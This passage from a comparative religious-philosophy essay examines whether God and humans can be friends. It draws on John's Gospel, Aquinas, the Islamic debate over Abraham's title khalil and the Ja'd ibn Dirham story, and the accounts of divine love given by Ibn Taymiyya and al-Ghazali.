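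O'Day looks instead to the frank friend whom Greek and Roman moralists admired. They worried about flatterers, and Plutarch, writing around AD 100, called frankness the language of friendship. The Greek word for it, *parrhesia*, appears nine times in John, more than in any other book of the New Testament. When the disciples think that Lazarus is only asleep, Jesus tells them plainly that he is dead (11:14). He promises to speak plainly to them about the Father (16:25), and he tells the high priest that he has spoken openly to the world (18:20). The word does not appear in 15:15, but O'Day finds the idea there because Jesus has told the disciples everything. Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, cited the same verse to show that a true friend hides nothing.

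Crook (2011), in *Fictive-friendship and the Fourth Gospel*, argues that when two people differ in status and in what they can give each other, the weaker one will not speak frankly, and the word "friend" only disguises his dependence. Crook calls this "fictive-friendship" and finds two examples of it in John.

The objection is serious for O'Day because most of her examples show Jesus being frank with others, and frankness is easier for the person in charge. But some people in the Gospel are frank with him too. Martha tells him that her brother Lazarus would not have died if he had been there (11:21). At the supper, Peter refuses to let Jesus wash his feet, and Thomas complains that the disciples have no idea where Jesus is going. Inequality therefore does not silence everyone, but Peter gives way almost at once, and none of the disciples changes Jesus' mind that evening as Moses changed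 God's.

### Obedience between friends

Frankness explains why Jesus confides in the disciples, but not why his friends should obey him. Culy explains their obedience by starting from the ancient saying that two close friends share one soul. Such friends want the same things, so each gladly does what the other wishes. Jesus describes obedience in this way a few verses earlier, when he says that the disciples will remain in his love if they keep his commandments, just as he has kept his Father's and remains in his love (15:10). John presents Jesus as sharing fully in the Father's divinity, so the Son's obedience cannot mean that his nature is inferior. Plough adds that Jesus gives such commands to entrust his friends with a part in the mission that his Father gave him.

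One explanation of 15:14 compares the disciples' obedience to Jesus with his own obedience to the Father. It is the best explanation because Jesus makes the comparison himself. It shows that obedience and intimacy can go together. It does not show that the disciples are Jesus' equals, since the Father commands the Son and the Son commands the disciples, never the reverse. Culy takes the promise that the disciples may ask for anything in Jesus' name to mean that they will ask for what Jesus also wants. Their agreement with him is real, but it comes almost entirely from adjusting their wishes to his.

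### When the superior comes down

The gap between God and a human being can close if the human is raised to God's level or if God comes down. Christians believe that God came down in the incarnation, when the Son of God became a man without ceasing to be God.

Cicero had similarly advised that in human friendships the superior should put himself on a level with the inferior. Culy sees Jesus doing this at the start of the supper, when he takes off his robe, ties a towel around himself and washes the disciples' feet, which was a servant's job. In 15:15 Jesus says "I have called you friends", as if referring to an earlier occasion, but John has not recorded one. Culy suggests that he means the footwashing, and O'Day also thinks that the disciples became his friends then.

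Eng disagrees, because Jesus immediately says that the disciples are right to call him Lord and that a slave is not greater than his master (13:13–16). Eng has a point, since a master can serve others without giving up his rank.

But the incarnation goes further than such a gesture, because in it God lived a whole human life. In John, Jesus gets tired, weeps at Lazarus's tomb and asks a Samaritan woman for a drink of water. He has the same human nature as his disciples, and they travel together, eat together and, as Plough notes, keep a common purse. He can also receive gifts from people, as when Lazarus's sister Mary pours expensive perfume on his feet. And he can die for his friends, which Aristotle's gods could not do because they were immortal.

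People can no longer offer Jesus a drink. O'Day says that the mark of friendship with him is what people do for him, which means loving one another. When Peter says that he loves Jesus, Jesus answers, "Feed my sheep." Friends of Jesus return his love by caring for other people, who, unlike him, need the help.

The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, whom Culy cites, observes that if Jesus had kept to the rule that only equals can be friends, he would have had to stay in heaven. Thomas Aquinas, who also wrote a commentary on John, accepts the rule in his *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated by Joseph Rickaby as *Of God and His Creatures*). He argues that because friendship rests on "a certain equality" and very unequal persons cannot be friends, it was fitting for God to become man so that human beings and God could be on familiar terms. Jews and Muslims do not believe that God became human,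 so they cannot resolve the problem of inequality this way.

In the following chapter, which *Contra Gentiles* (2021) reproduces, Aquinas says that the divine nature infinitely exceeds human nature and lost none of its excellence in the incarnation. One could object that the incarnation therefore left God as distant from human beings as before. The disciples ate and talked with a man, so perhaps they were friends only with Christ's humanity.

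The classical reply is that people befriend a person, not a nature. In the terms that the Council of Chalcedon adopted in 451, Christ is a single person with two natures, one divine and one human, so whoever befriended the man Jesus befriended God. Similarly, if you befriend a neighbour who is a judge, you have a judge for a friend, even if the two of you only talk about gardening.

For anyone who accepts the doctrine, the reply establishes that God has had human friends. Aristotle's remark about befriending a slave as a human being offers it some support. But the friends are equal only in their shared human nature. The disciples are not Jesus' equals when he answers their prayers, just as your neighbour is not your equal when he judges you in court. Aquinas hopes that through this friendship, people who know God in visible form will come to love what is invisible in him. When Philip asks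 at the supper to see the Father, Jesus answers that whoever has seen him has seen the Father (14:9).

Jesus did not remain visibly with the disciples, and he spends much of the supper explaining that he is about to leave. He promises that the Spirit will stay with them, and that he and his Father will make their home with anyone who loves him (14:16–23). Christians who never met Jesus can share life with him only in this way, which is harder to compare with eating salt together.

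## The Islamic dispute over Abraham's title

The Quran names a human being whom God befriended, although Islam has no incarnation to bring God down to the human level. In 4:125, God asks who could have a better religion than someone who submits to him, does good and follows the way of Abraham. The verse ends, "God took Abraham as a *khalil*."

In ordinary Arabic a *khalil* is an intimate friend. Isaiah's word *ohev* describes Abraham as loving God, whereas the Quran says that God "took" Abraham as a *khalil*. *Khalil Allah (Title)*, an article in the online Shi'i encyclopedia WikiShia, cites a commentator who takes this verb to mean that God chose Abraham. Jesus likewise tells his disciples that he chose them.

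The verse delighted at least one early listener. According to a hadith, a report handed down about Muhammad and his companions, Muhammad sent a man named Mu'adh to Yemen. When Mu'adh recited the verse there at the dawn prayer, someone behind him remarked how happy Abraham's mother must be. Later theologians worried about what the verse implied about God.

### Friend or man in need

Abraham is God's friend if his title, *khalil*, comes from *khulla* (intimate friendship), but only a man who needs God if it comes from *khalla* (need or poverty). The two nouns can look the same because Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels.

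The derivation of *khalil* from need had some support in old poetry. The pre-Islamic poet Zuhayr praised a chief who never made excuses about his money when a *khalil* came begging, and the word there seems to mean a poor man.

Theologians had a further reason to like the reading "a man in need of God." "Friend" describes both parties, so if Abraham is God's friend, it is natural to suppose that God enjoys Abraham's company and would miss him. That would liken God to his creatures, an error that Muslim theologians called *tashbih*, and the Quran states that nothing is like God (42:11). The other reading avoids this because it describes only Abraham. It also fits God's aseity, since only Abraham is in need.

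Ibn Qutayba, a ninth-century Sunni writer, asked how the title would honour Abraham if it meant only that he needed God, since everyone needs God.

One answer is that Abraham dealt with his need in an unusual way. Muhammad Husayn Tabataba'i, a twentieth-century Shi'i commentator, prefers the derivation from need. WikiShia reports that he relies on a hadith in which Abraham received the title because he asked only God for help. This makes the title an honour again, but the hadith explains why Abraham received it, not what the word means. The hadith would fit "friend" just as well, since people in trouble often turn only to their closest friend.

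Other Shi'i commentators read the word as "friend". They include Tabrisi in the twelfth century and, more recently, Makarim Shirazi, who insists that it can mean nothing else when God uses it of Abraham. (The Sufi mystic Ibn Arabi had a third derivation, from a word for one thing permeating another.)

Al-Zamakhshari, a twelfth-century commentator, took a middle position. He belonged to the Mu'tazilites, a school of kalam (theology conducted by rational argument) that was especially strict about God's unlikeness to creatures. He accepted that *khalil* means "friend" but called it a metaphor for how God chose Abraham and honoured him in ways that resemble how a friend treats a friend. The word's derivation alone therefore does not settle the dispute, because a theologian could accept that it means "friend" and still deny that God had one.

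Hadiths about how Abraham earned the title give more practical reasons. A tenth-century Shi'i collection has a chapter of them, including that he prostrated himself often, prayed at night, fed the needy and was a good host. In another report, Ja'far al-Sadiq, an eighth-century descendant of Muhammad whom Shi'is revere as an imam, says that God took Abraham first as a servant, then as a prophet, then as a messenger and finally as a friend. Friendship therefore ranks above prophecy in this report, but nothing in it suggests that Abraham stopped being a servant when he became a friend.

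### The story of Ja'd ibn Dirham

According to a famous story, the theologian Ja'd ibn Dirham was killed for denying Abraham's title. Ja'd lived under the Umayyads, the dynasty that ruled the Muslim empire from 661 to 750, and had tutored the prince who became its last caliph. The story takes place on the Day of Sacrifices, when Muslims slaughter animals in memory of Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son. Khalid al-Qasri, the governor of Iraq, told the congregation to go and make their offerings. He said he would sacrifice Ja'd, who claimed that God had not taken Abraham as a *khalil* and had not spoken to Moses. Khalid then came down from the pulpit and cut Ja'd's throat.

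The two denials concern Abraham and Moses, the two men whose friendship with God the Hebrew Bible describes. They contradict the Quran almost word for word, which says in 4:164 that God spoke to Moses. It is hard to believe that a Muslim theologian would have put his view so bluntly. Gerald Hawting's *The Case of Ja'd b. Dirham and the Punishment of 'Heretics'* (2009) gives a milder version of the charge, in which Ja'd objected to the idea that God has friends, or speaks, in the way human beings do. Many respectable theologians would have agreed. His enemies may have turned this objection into a denial that Abraham was God's friend at all.

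The rest of the story is also uncertain. Ibn Kathir's fourteenth-century history places the execution in Kufa, according to the translation reproduced in Salafi Dawah Manchester's *4 excerpts from al bidaayah wan nihaayah* (2020), while other versions place it in Wasit, another Iraqi city. Modern writers often date Ja'd's death to about 742, but Khalid had lost the governorship in 738. One version doesn't mention the Day of Sacrifices. Hawting discusses other accounts that link executions with that day, so the sermon may be a storyteller's motif.

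The written sources that Hawting examines date from the later ninth century, more than a hundred years after the event. The collector al-Bayhaqi's version, which Hadith Unlocked reproduces, passed through three generations of one family before it reached him. The family might well have preserved an eyewitness's memory, but they might also have embellished it.

Several of the ninth-century authors were writing against the "Jahmiyya", the supposed followers of Jahm ibn Safwan, whom later tradition described as Ja'd's pupil. Ibn Kathir traces the heresy from Ja'd to Jahm, then to the theologian Bishr al-Marisi, and finally to Ahmad ibn Abi Du'ad. Ibn Abi Du'ad was a leading judge in the inquisition of 833 to about 851, when the caliphs tried to make scholars profess that God had created the Quran. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the inquisition's most famous victim, refused. His admirers had good reason to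 trace his persecutors' doctrine to a heretic, especially one whom a governor had already killed.

Why the Umayyads would have killed Ja'd is also uncertain. Marsham, in *Public Execution in the Umayyad Period*, quotes Hawting's conclusion that their punishments for heretics were "still quite arbitrary" and followed inherited custom. Judd (2011), in *Muslim Persecution of Heretics during the Marwānid Period (64–132/684–750)*, argues instead that the dynasty developed a systematic policy of silencing dissenters by calling them heretics. On either view, politics could have mattered as much as theology. Jahm's death also had a political context. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jahm b. Ṣafwān* recounts that he served as secretary to the leader of a revolt and that the government's police chief executed him in 746, after his protector was killed in battle.

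Khalid probably had a man named Ja'd killed in Iraq, but the story is much better evidence of ninth-century opinion. By then, scholars who relied on hadith had come to regard denying Abraham's friendship with God as a heresy that deserved death.

Those who defended Abraham's title as God's friend saw its denial as part of a larger error. In the teaching that later writers ascribe to Jahm, God is the absolute Other, without attributes and beyond all definition. *Ibn Ḥanbal's Refutation of the Jahmiyya* (McLaren, 2020) describes a treatise that carries Ibn Hanbal's name, though its earliest version took shape in the tenth century, after his death. In the treatise, Jahm argues that a being unlike any other cannot speak, so God must speak through one of his creatures. By the same reasoning, God cannot have a friend, because if no human word applies to him, "befriends" cannot apply any more than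 "speaks" does.

### Room for one friend

Muhammad used the word *khalil* of himself in a hadith that Sunnis regard as among the most reliable. In one version, he says that if he were to take a *khalil* other than his Lord, he would take Abu Bakr, his close companion and later the first caliph, but that they share the brotherhood of Islam. In another, reportedly spoken five days before he died, he says he cannot take any of his followers as a *khalil* because God has taken him as one, just as God took Abraham.

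Sunnis cited the saying for political purposes, to argue that Abu Bakr stood above the other companions, whereas Shi'is hold that Muhammad's cousin Ali should have succeeded him. The saying also shows what early Muslims thought the word meant.

First, Muhammad's saying about Abu Bakr is evidence against the derivation from need. The Quran says "God took Abraham as a *khalil*", and Muhammad uses the same construction when he speaks of taking Abu Bakr. If a *khalil* is a person in need, Muhammad was saying that he would have liked Abu Bakr as a dependant, which would be an odd thing to say about a man who had spent his own money on the cause. "Friend" makes sense in both places.

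Second, *khulla* must be more than love. When someone asked Muhammad whom he loved most, he named his wife Aisha and then her father, Abu Bakr. He could love several people, and say so, without disloyalty to God. *Khulla* is a love that fills the heart and leaves no room for a second friend of the same kind. Aristotle also thought that nobody could have the fullest kind of friendship with many people at once, partly because it resembles an excess of feeling, which people naturally have for only one person.

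The exclusiveness applies only to the human friend, since God has taken both Abraham and Muhammad as friends. WikiShia notes that Shi'i hadiths and prayers also give the title to Ali and his son Husayn. To the objection that this makes the friendship lopsided, a Muslim theologian would probably reply that God's attention, unlike a human's, is unlimited, so God takes nothing from Abraham by befriending Muhammad.

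Together, the two versions of the hadith also describe a mutual friendship, which neither Isaiah nor Quran 4:125 does. In one, God takes Muhammad as a *khalil*, and in the other, Muhammad calls his Lord his only *khalil*.

### Love as obedience and reward

Most believers would never be a *khalil* of God, but the Quran also speaks of love between God and ordinary people. In 5:54 God promises to bring "a people whom he loves and who love him". The Ash'arites, who became the leading Sunni school of kalam, could not reject such a verse, so they reinterpreted it. Katz (2022), in *What Muslim Scholars Talk About When They Talk About Love*, describes them as denying that God could feel love or be the object of it as an emotion.

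The argument about God's love starts from human love, which is an inclination towards something that pleases people or that they lack. God lacks nothing and nothing can change him, so he cannot incline towards anything. When the Quran says that God loves people who do good, it must therefore mean that he wills to reward them.

These theologians made a similar argument about human love for God. They classed love as a form of will, and held that a person can will only what may or may not come about. God exists eternally and necessarily, so it makes no sense to will him. A person can will to obey him, however, and they concluded that this is what loving God means. Al-Ghazali, himself an Ash'arite, rejected this account of human love and argued that people can love God in the full sense.

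The favourite proof text for the view that loving God means obeying him was Quran 3:31. In it, God instructs Muhammad to tell people that if they love God, they should follow Muhammad, and God will then love them and forgive their sins. Ibn Battal, an eleventh-century commentator from Muslim Spain, cites the verse when he defines love of the Creator as obeying him and not disobeying him. But the verse gives love as a reason for following Muhammad. If loving God were the same as following Muhammad, the first half would mean "if you follow me, follow me". Obedience may well be the best evidence of love without being the same thing.

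Ibn Battal himself seems to want more than obedience. He says that a person who remembers what God has done for him, which he did not deserve and cannot repay, must love God above everything else. This sounds like gratitude, which following instructions does not usually produce.

The kalam account fully protects God's transcendence and aseity, but it leaves very little of friendship. A conscientious employer intends to pay his staff, and they intend to do what he asks, but they could all keep their word for forty years without caring whether they saw each other again. Aristotle's best friends wish each other good for the other's sake. On the Ash'arite account, God wills the good of those who obey him without any advantage to himself, but this makes him a benefactor rather than a friend, and they have only obedience to give back, not goodwill.

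### Ibn Taymiyya's reply

Ibn Taymiyya, a Syrian jurist who died in 1328, wrote a book of about 200 pages on the fundamentals of love, which Katz analyses in detail. He is an unlikely champion of love. He fought with much of the religious establishment of his day and condemned the ecstatic dancing of the Sufis, Islam's mystics, and he is now a hero of the Salafis, who want to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims.

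He begins by claiming that love causes every action and movement in the world. People act because they love something and hold back because they dislike something, so nobody would act in a religion without love. Angels move the winds and the heavenly bodies out of love for God. Living things love what benefits them, and every benefit ultimately comes from God, so God is the proper object of the greatest love.

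Ibn Taymiyya defines worship as the utmost love combined with the utmost humility. A prisoner who is humble before a guard he hates is not worshipping him, and neither is a father who adores his small son but does not bow to him. By this definition, if the Ash'arites were right that nobody can really love God, nobody could really worship him either.

Ibn Taymiyya also insists that the love is mutual, and that God's love cannot be another name for his will. His best argument for the second point is in a different work, the *Tadmuriyya*, on God's attributes. His opponents accept that God has a will, but they treat his love as a metaphor, because love in human beings is an inclination and God has none. Ibn Taymiyya answers that human will is also an inclination, towards getting some benefit or avoiding some harm. He argues that if God can have a will that suits him, without the human weakness,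 he can have love in the same way.

This is a strong reply to the Ash'arites, because they cannot deny that God has a will. It would not have troubled Jahm, who was willing to deny all the attributes. Ibn Taymiyya's own position is also open to an objection. He holds that God's love is real but that nobody can say what it is like for God to love, so saying that God loves a friend "in a manner that befits him" arguably explains too little about that love.

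Ibn Taymiyya is clear that love is a feeling, at least on the human side. He writes that it has "delight, sorrow, and weeping" and can absorb a person's heart to the point of self-destruction. He even praises mystics and holy fools for their love of God while condemning what they do because of it. But he considers feeling a poor guide, because people are bad judges of what is good for them and need God's commands to know what to love. In his reading of Quran 3:31, love comes first and obedience necessarily follows. Sin weakens this love but never destroys it in a sincere believer.

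### How much friendship is left

Katz points out that *mahabba*, Ibn Taymiyya's word for love, also translates *philia* in the Arabic version of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Ibn Taymiyya could therefore have said that God and believers have *philia* for each other. This alone would not make them friends, because Aristotle's word also covered a shepherd's care for his sheep.

None of the writers in this dispute claims equality with God, and Ibn Taymiyya includes inequality in his definition of worship without seeing it as an obstacle to love. Katz argues that premodern writers, Christian as well as Muslim, often thought that love held a hierarchy together and that each person showed love by accepting his place. Aristotle allowed for friendships between unequals, but not between parties as far apart as God and a human being.

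Ibn Taymiyya explains how love between God and humans can be mutual much better than the kalam theologians do. In his view, God loves believers and they love him back, whereas Aristotle thought gods did not return human affection. Human love still gives God nothing he lacked. Ibn Battal's debtor can never repay what he has received and can only give what he has, as Aristotle said of people's debts to their parents and the gods.

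Friends in Aristotle's sense also share a life, and one sign of this is that they take pleasure and pain in the same things. For Ibn Taymiyya, people who love God learn to love what God loves and hate what God hates, including God's enemies, and he concluded that they should fight the Mongols who were invading Syria. This is more than distant respect, though only the people change what they love and hate to match God.

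In Quran 11:74–76, Abraham argues with God on behalf of Lot's people, as he does in Genesis. God calls him forbearing and tender-hearted, then tells him to drop the matter because the command has already gone out. God does not mind that his friend has spoken up, but the plea does not change the outcome. The chapter does not report Abraham's words, and it has no equivalent of the bargaining in Genesis, where he lowers the number of righteous people needed to spare Sodom from fifty to ten.

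Free agreement is the hardest test for Ibn Taymiyya's account to meet. He holds that believers have a duty to love God's commands and that resenting them is itself a sin. He also thinks that legal punishments can help retrain a sinner's desires by attaching pain to what the sinner used to enjoy. Such methods may well produce obedience, and perhaps in time a real change of heart, but people don't use them to make friends.

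Yet people can love under command without feeling forced. Ibn Baydakin al-Turkumani, a contemporary of Ibn Taymiyya, tells of a man who woke to find that he loved obedience and hated disobedience. He was so happy that he pranced around the house, and his wife asked why he was walking that way. He replied that God had become his Lord and he had become God's slave, having previously been a slave to himself, and asked who had a better right to rejoice. He plainly loves God, and would have been surprised to hear that he needed a higher status than slave. In John's Gospel, by contrast, Jesus stops calling his disciples slaves when he makes them his friends.

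## Al-Ghazali on how a person can love God

Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (died 1111) wrote one of the most influential Muslim arguments against reducing love of God to obedience, as theologians of his own Ash'arite school had done. He taught law at the Nizamiyya, a leading college in Baghdad, until a spiritual crisis in 1095, when he concluded that he was teaching for position and public recognition. He gave up the post and lived for eleven years as a Sufi. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, a work of forty books, he tried to restore inner sincerity to Muslim practice. Book 36 is about love, and Eric Ormsby has translated it as *Al-Ghazali on Love, Longing, Intimacy and Contentment*.

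Al-Ghazali ranks love above every other stage on the way to God. Repentance, patience and renunciation lead up to it, and longing, intimacy and contentment follow from it. Anyone who denied that people can love God would also have to deny the three stages that follow from love.

### Can love cross the gap?

Some scholars denied that a person can love God. Ascione (2025), in *Parables of the Lovers*, quotes their reason from Ormsby's translation: genuine love is "inconceivable except between the same genus and species". On this view, people can obey God but cannot love him, because he is not of their kind. Tornero Poveda (2025), in *En los límites del islam*, notes that the historian Ignaz Goldziher compared this argument to the chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle says the gods are too distant for friendship.

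Al-Ghazali argues that obedience is the fruit of love, so love must come first. He also quotes the Quran's statement that believers are "more ardent" in their love of God (2:165), which implies that love comes in degrees. Fazlul Karim's abridged English version, Ghazzali's *Revival of Religious Learnings*, includes a story in which the angel of death comes for Abraham, who asks whether anyone has ever seen a friend take a friend's life. God appeals to Abraham's affection instead of giving an order, asking whether anyone has ever seen a friend unwilling to meet his friend. Abraham then tells the angel to go ahead.

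Al-Ghazali defines love as an inclination towards what gives pleasure, and says that people can only love what they know. This raises a difficulty because nobody can see, hear or touch God. He points out that Muhammad named prayer among the things he loved most in this world, along with perfume and women, though prayer does not please any of the bodily senses. He concludes that people must have another faculty, which he calls the heart or the intellect, and which animals lack.

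### Five causes of love

Al-Ghazali lists five causes of love: one's own existence and perfection, benefits received, goodness that brings one no benefit, beauty, and a hidden affinity between lover and beloved. He illustrates each cause with examples from ordinary life and argues that it is fully present only in God.

Al-Ghazali argues that everyone loves his own existence, and loves his health, property and children partly because they support or extend it. Even a person in torment who longs for death really wants the suffering to stop. God keeps each person in existence at every moment, so anyone who loves his own life ought to love God, just as a man scorched by the sun who loves the shade should love the tree that casts it. People often enjoy shade without thinking of the tree, but al-Ghazali would say that those who overlook God in this way are ignorant of themselves and of their Lord.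 His argument is about what people would love if they understood their situation, so it does not require that everyone already loves God.

People also cannot help loving those who do them good. According to al-Ghazali, Muhammad prayed that no sinner would ever do him a kindness, in case he came to love the man for it. But even if someone gives you his entire fortune, God created the man, the money and the wish to give it away, so the man is like a treasurer paying out a king's money on the king's orders. Human givers also always get something in return, even if only praise or a reward in the next life, whereas God gains nothing by giving. God's aseity makes it hard to see what people could give him, but for al-Ghazali it is also a reason to love him.

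So far this is love of someone useful, which Aristotle ranked well below love of a person for what he is. The next two causes of love don't depend on usefulness. If you hear of a just and generous king in a distant country, you warm to him even though he will never do anything for you, and you dislike a cruel one even though he will never harm you. For al-Ghazali, God's goodness deserves this kind of love most of all. Khalid (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Augustine’s De Trinitate and Ghazāli’s Kitāb al-maḥabba*, explains how al-Ghazali finds this goodness in the human body, where God has supplied what people cannot live without, such as internal organs, what is useful, such as hands, and what is merely beautiful, such as the curve of the eyebrows.

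Al-Ghazali argues that people also love beauty for itself, as when they enjoy looking at running water without wanting to drink it. He considers a thing beautiful when it has the perfections proper to its kind, so a character can be beautiful as well as a face. Muslims love prophets and the founders of their schools of law, whom they have never seen, and some would die for them. They admire these people for their knowledge, power and freedom from faults, all of which God has without limit. Nobody could ever catch up with God, though the most ignorant person alive could in principle catch up with the most learned.

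For al-Ghazali, people who love God in this way do not seek a reward. In one of his stories, Jesus meets some emaciated worshippers who say they fear hell and hope for paradise. He tells them they fear one created thing and hope for another. He then meets others who worship God out of love, and calls them God's true friends. Rabi'a, an eighth-century mystic from Basra, said that if she worshipped from fear of hell or greed for paradise, she would be no better than a hired labourer. When someone asked her about paradise, she answered, "First the neighbour, then the house," meaning that God came before paradise.

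Aristotle would have recognised this as love of someone for what he is, but it is still not friendship, because admiration can be one-sided. The distant king does not know that his admirers exist. God does know his admirers, but al-Ghazali still has to show that God loves them.

### Munasaba

Al-Ghazali accepts his opponents' principle that like loves like, and argues that human beings are, in a way, like God. He calls this affinity *munasaba* and considers it the greatest and most powerful cause of love, and also the rarest. He could have rejected the principle, since none of the four causes discussed so far requires the lover and the beloved to be alike.

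Tornero Poveda, who translates most of the passage into Spanish, thinks earlier researchers largely overlooked it. The passage begins by observing that children seek out other children, birds keep to their own species, and a carpenter gets on better with another carpenter than with a farmer. But sometimes two people become attached when neither has beauty or money to attract the other. Muhammad explained this by comparing spirits to troops called up for service, among whom those who recognise one another become friends.

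Arabic treatises on love had long explained human attraction by affinity, and cited Plato's myth that lovers are the separated halves of one original being. Al-Ghazali seems to have been the first to make affinity central to the love of God. Tornero Poveda could not find this idea in al-Makki's *Nourishment of Hearts*, a tenth-century Sufi work that al-Ghazali used heavily.

Al-Ghazali is willing to write about one part of this affinity, which is that people can acquire some of God's qualities, such as knowledge, kindness and mercy, and can guide others to the truth as God does. This brings them nearer to God in character, though not in place. But he does not think they ever have these qualities as God has them. Khalid notes that for al-Ghazali, God's perfection is absolute, whereas a creature is perfect only compared with something more defective, as a man is compared with a horse.

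The other part of the affinity belongs to human beings alone. Al-Ghazali says that nobody should write it down in books, and that those who travel far enough along the Sufi path will discover it for themselves. He nevertheless hints at it strongly. He cites the verse in which God breathes his spirit into Adam (15:29), and says that this is why the angels bowed down to him. He also cites the verse in which God tells Muhammad to answer people who ask about the spirit by saying that it comes from the *amr* of his Lord (17:85). The word usually means "command", but Tornero Poveda argues that al-Ghazali takes it to mean something closer to God's own essence.

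Al-Ghazali adds several hadiths. In one, God creates Adam in his image, as in Genesis. In another, God asks why Moses did not visit him when he was ill. Moses cannot understand how God could be ill. God explains that one of his servants was ill, and that Moses would have found God at the man's bedside. Jesus says something very similar in Matthew 25. In a third hadith, God says that a servant keeps drawing nearer to him through voluntary devotions until God loves him, and that God then becomes the ear with which the servant hears and the eye with which he sees.

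Al-Ghazali warns that some people have read such sayings and imagined God with a body, while others have gone beyond affinity and claimed to be one with God. In his view, Christians made this second mistake about Jesus, and so did the man who said, "I am the Truth". He means al-Hallaj, a mystic whom the authorities in Baghdad executed in 922. Al-Ghazali says that very few people have avoided both errors and also understood the secret, which he does not reveal.

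According to Tornero Poveda, al-Ghazali regards the human spirit as immaterial and created by God but everlasting, whereas most Ash'arites thought it material and perishable. A treatise attributed to him, perhaps wrongly, denies that God broke off a part of himself to make the spirit, and uses sunlight as a comparison. Another book of the *Revival* describes a resemblance to God that is much less flattering than kindness or mercy but easier to observe. There al-Ghazali finds evidence of the spirit's origin in people's desire to know everything and to have power over everyone, and he quotes a Sufi saying that every human being would like to be God, as Pharaoh did.

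The idea that a person can love God was dangerous because Muslims profess that God is one and that nothing is like him. The risk was already clear from the case of al-Hallaj, whose first arrest the jurist Ibn Dawud had helped bring about. Ibn Dawud, who had written the first Arabic treatise on love, argued that love is mutual, so love between God and a person would make them equals.

Ibn Arabi, a mystic himself, criticised al-Ghazali by name. He said that there is no affinity between God and his creation, since something eternal can have nothing in common with something that had a beginning, and he made beauty the main cause of love for God instead. Ibn Taymiyya agreed with al-Ghazali that people can really love God, but accused him in passing of teaching that God dwells in creatures and is one with them. According to an eighteenth-century commentator, Ibn Taymiyya's pupil Ibn Qayyim also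 objected, asking what affinity there could be between the Creator and a thing of water and clay.

Ibn Taymiyya's charge is unfair, because al-Ghazali explicitly rejects both indwelling and union. Ibn Arabi's is harder to answer. Two carpenters are alike because they do the same work, but if God's kindness is wholly different from a person's, it is not clear that being kind makes anyone like God. If it is the same sort of thing on a larger scale, God is less transcendent than al-Ghazali believes. Aquinas, who also counts likeness among the causes of love, faced the same difficulty. Al-Ghazali stops before explaining how the spirit can resemble God without being divine.

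Al-Ghazali can use *munasaba* to answer Aristotle, who thought a man could come close enough to a god for friendship only by ceasing to be a man. Al-Ghazali thinks the spirit God breathed into Adam is what makes people human, so a person who grows more like God becomes more fully human, though never God's equal.

### When only one of the two moves

Affinity explains why a person would love God. Al-Ghazali insists that God also loves people, and quotes several verses of the Quran that say so. But he agrees with other Ash'arites that God, who lacks nothing, cannot feel love as an inclination.

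Al-Ghazali concludes that "love" has a different meaning when God is the one who loves. In the definition that Khalid quotes from Ormsby's translation, God loves a person by removing a veil from his heart, so that his heart sees God, and by enabling him to draw near. God has willed this from eternity. The person's love for God is a desire for a perfection he does not yet have.

Al-Ghazali argues that a person can draw near to God, by growing in knowledge and goodness, without God changing. He compares this to two people coming closer together, which can happen when both walk or when one stands still and the other walks. When God says in the hadith that a servant keeps approaching "until I love him", al-Ghazali must therefore take the change to be in the servant.

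Augustine, the North African bishop, had made a similar argument in *On the Trinity*, which he finished some time after 420. One of the Psalms calls God a refuge. Augustine says that when someone flees to God and he becomes their refuge, "the change takes place in us" rather than in God. People are worse before they take refuge in God and better afterwards. Augustine also thinks God cannot begin loving someone with a love that he did not have before.

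Khalid is right that the two arguments are very close, but only Augustine can appeal to the Trinity. He believes that the Holy Spirit is love, so there was love between persons in God before there was anyone else to love. The Spirit is also the love with which people love God in return. Al-Ghazali's God is a single person with no equal. Ascione reports that for al-Ghazali all love is ultimately God's love for himself, because nothing else truly exists.

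A love that never changes can still be a return of love, if "return" only means that each loves the other. A mother who has loved her son since before he was born does not have to start loving him when, at the age of three, he first tells her that he loves her, yet his love is still returned. Al-Ghazali's God also gives people the sight of himself, whereas in the kalam account of his love he merely hands out rewards. Letting someone come close is much more like friendship than giving him a reward he has earned.

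But the mother is delighted when her son says it, and she would be hurt if he stopped. Nothing a person does can please or hurt al-Ghazali's God in this way. God and the person love each other, but God's love is not a response to the person's. Yet some of the sayings al-Ghazali quotes describe a God who is more affected by people than this. In one, God tells David that people would die of love if they knew how anxiously he waits for them. Al-Ghazali would have to treat the waiting as a figure of speech, as other Ash'arites did with God's love.

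Al-Ghazali's theory also makes it hard to say that a person loves God freely. He argues that a human benefactor deserves no credit because God created his wish to give. By the same reasoning, God creates a person's wish to love him. Tornero Poveda cites al-Ghazali's view that people are "compelled to choose", because they must follow their strongest motive, which God creates. Al-Ghazali compares people who believe they act by their own power to children at a puppet show who have not noticed the strings.

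Tornero Poveda agrees with Hegel that spirit is essentially free, and so concludes that al-Ghazali's whole doctrine of the spirit is an illusion. That is too severe, since al-Ghazali never accepted Hegel's definition. The Ash'arites held that people "acquire" the acts that God creates in them, and on al-Ghazali's account a person who loves God does at least want to love him. But God also creates that wanting, so it is odd to call the love an agreement between the two.

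### Burkh's prayer for rain

Al-Ghazali's stories about intimacy give people a much more active part. His word for intimacy is *uns*, which suggests being at ease in someone's company. Those who love God feel longing when they think of what they cannot yet see of him, and *uns* when they are aware of him as present. Such people like to be alone, and even in a crowd they are inwardly alone with God. When Ibrahim ibn Adham, an early Sufi, had just come down from a mountain, someone asked him where he had been. He replied that he had come from intimacy with God.

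Al-Ghazali's version of a shared life with God can be very exclusive. In one story, God tells Moses that a slave named Burkh is dear to him but has one fault: he enjoys the morning breeze. God explains that whoever loves him should take comfort in nothing else.

The same Burkh is al-Ghazali's best example of how boldly an intimate of God may speak. In Karim's version of al-Ghazali, which spells the name Barkh, the Israelites have suffered seven years of famine, and Moses goes out with seventy thousand people to pray for rain. God refuses to answer them because of their sins, and tells Moses to have Burkh pray instead. Moses searches for him without success, until one day he meets a black slave on the road, with a cloth tied round his neck and earth on his forehead from bowing in prayer, and realises he is Burkh.

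Burkh's prayer is mostly a list of complaints. He asks whether this is how God behaves, and whether this is God's famous patience. Have the springs run low? Have the winds stopped obeying God, or has he run out of supplies? Was God not forgiving before he created sinners? The rain starts almost before Burkh has finished, and by noon the grass is knee-high. God then tells Moses that Burkh makes him laugh three times a day.

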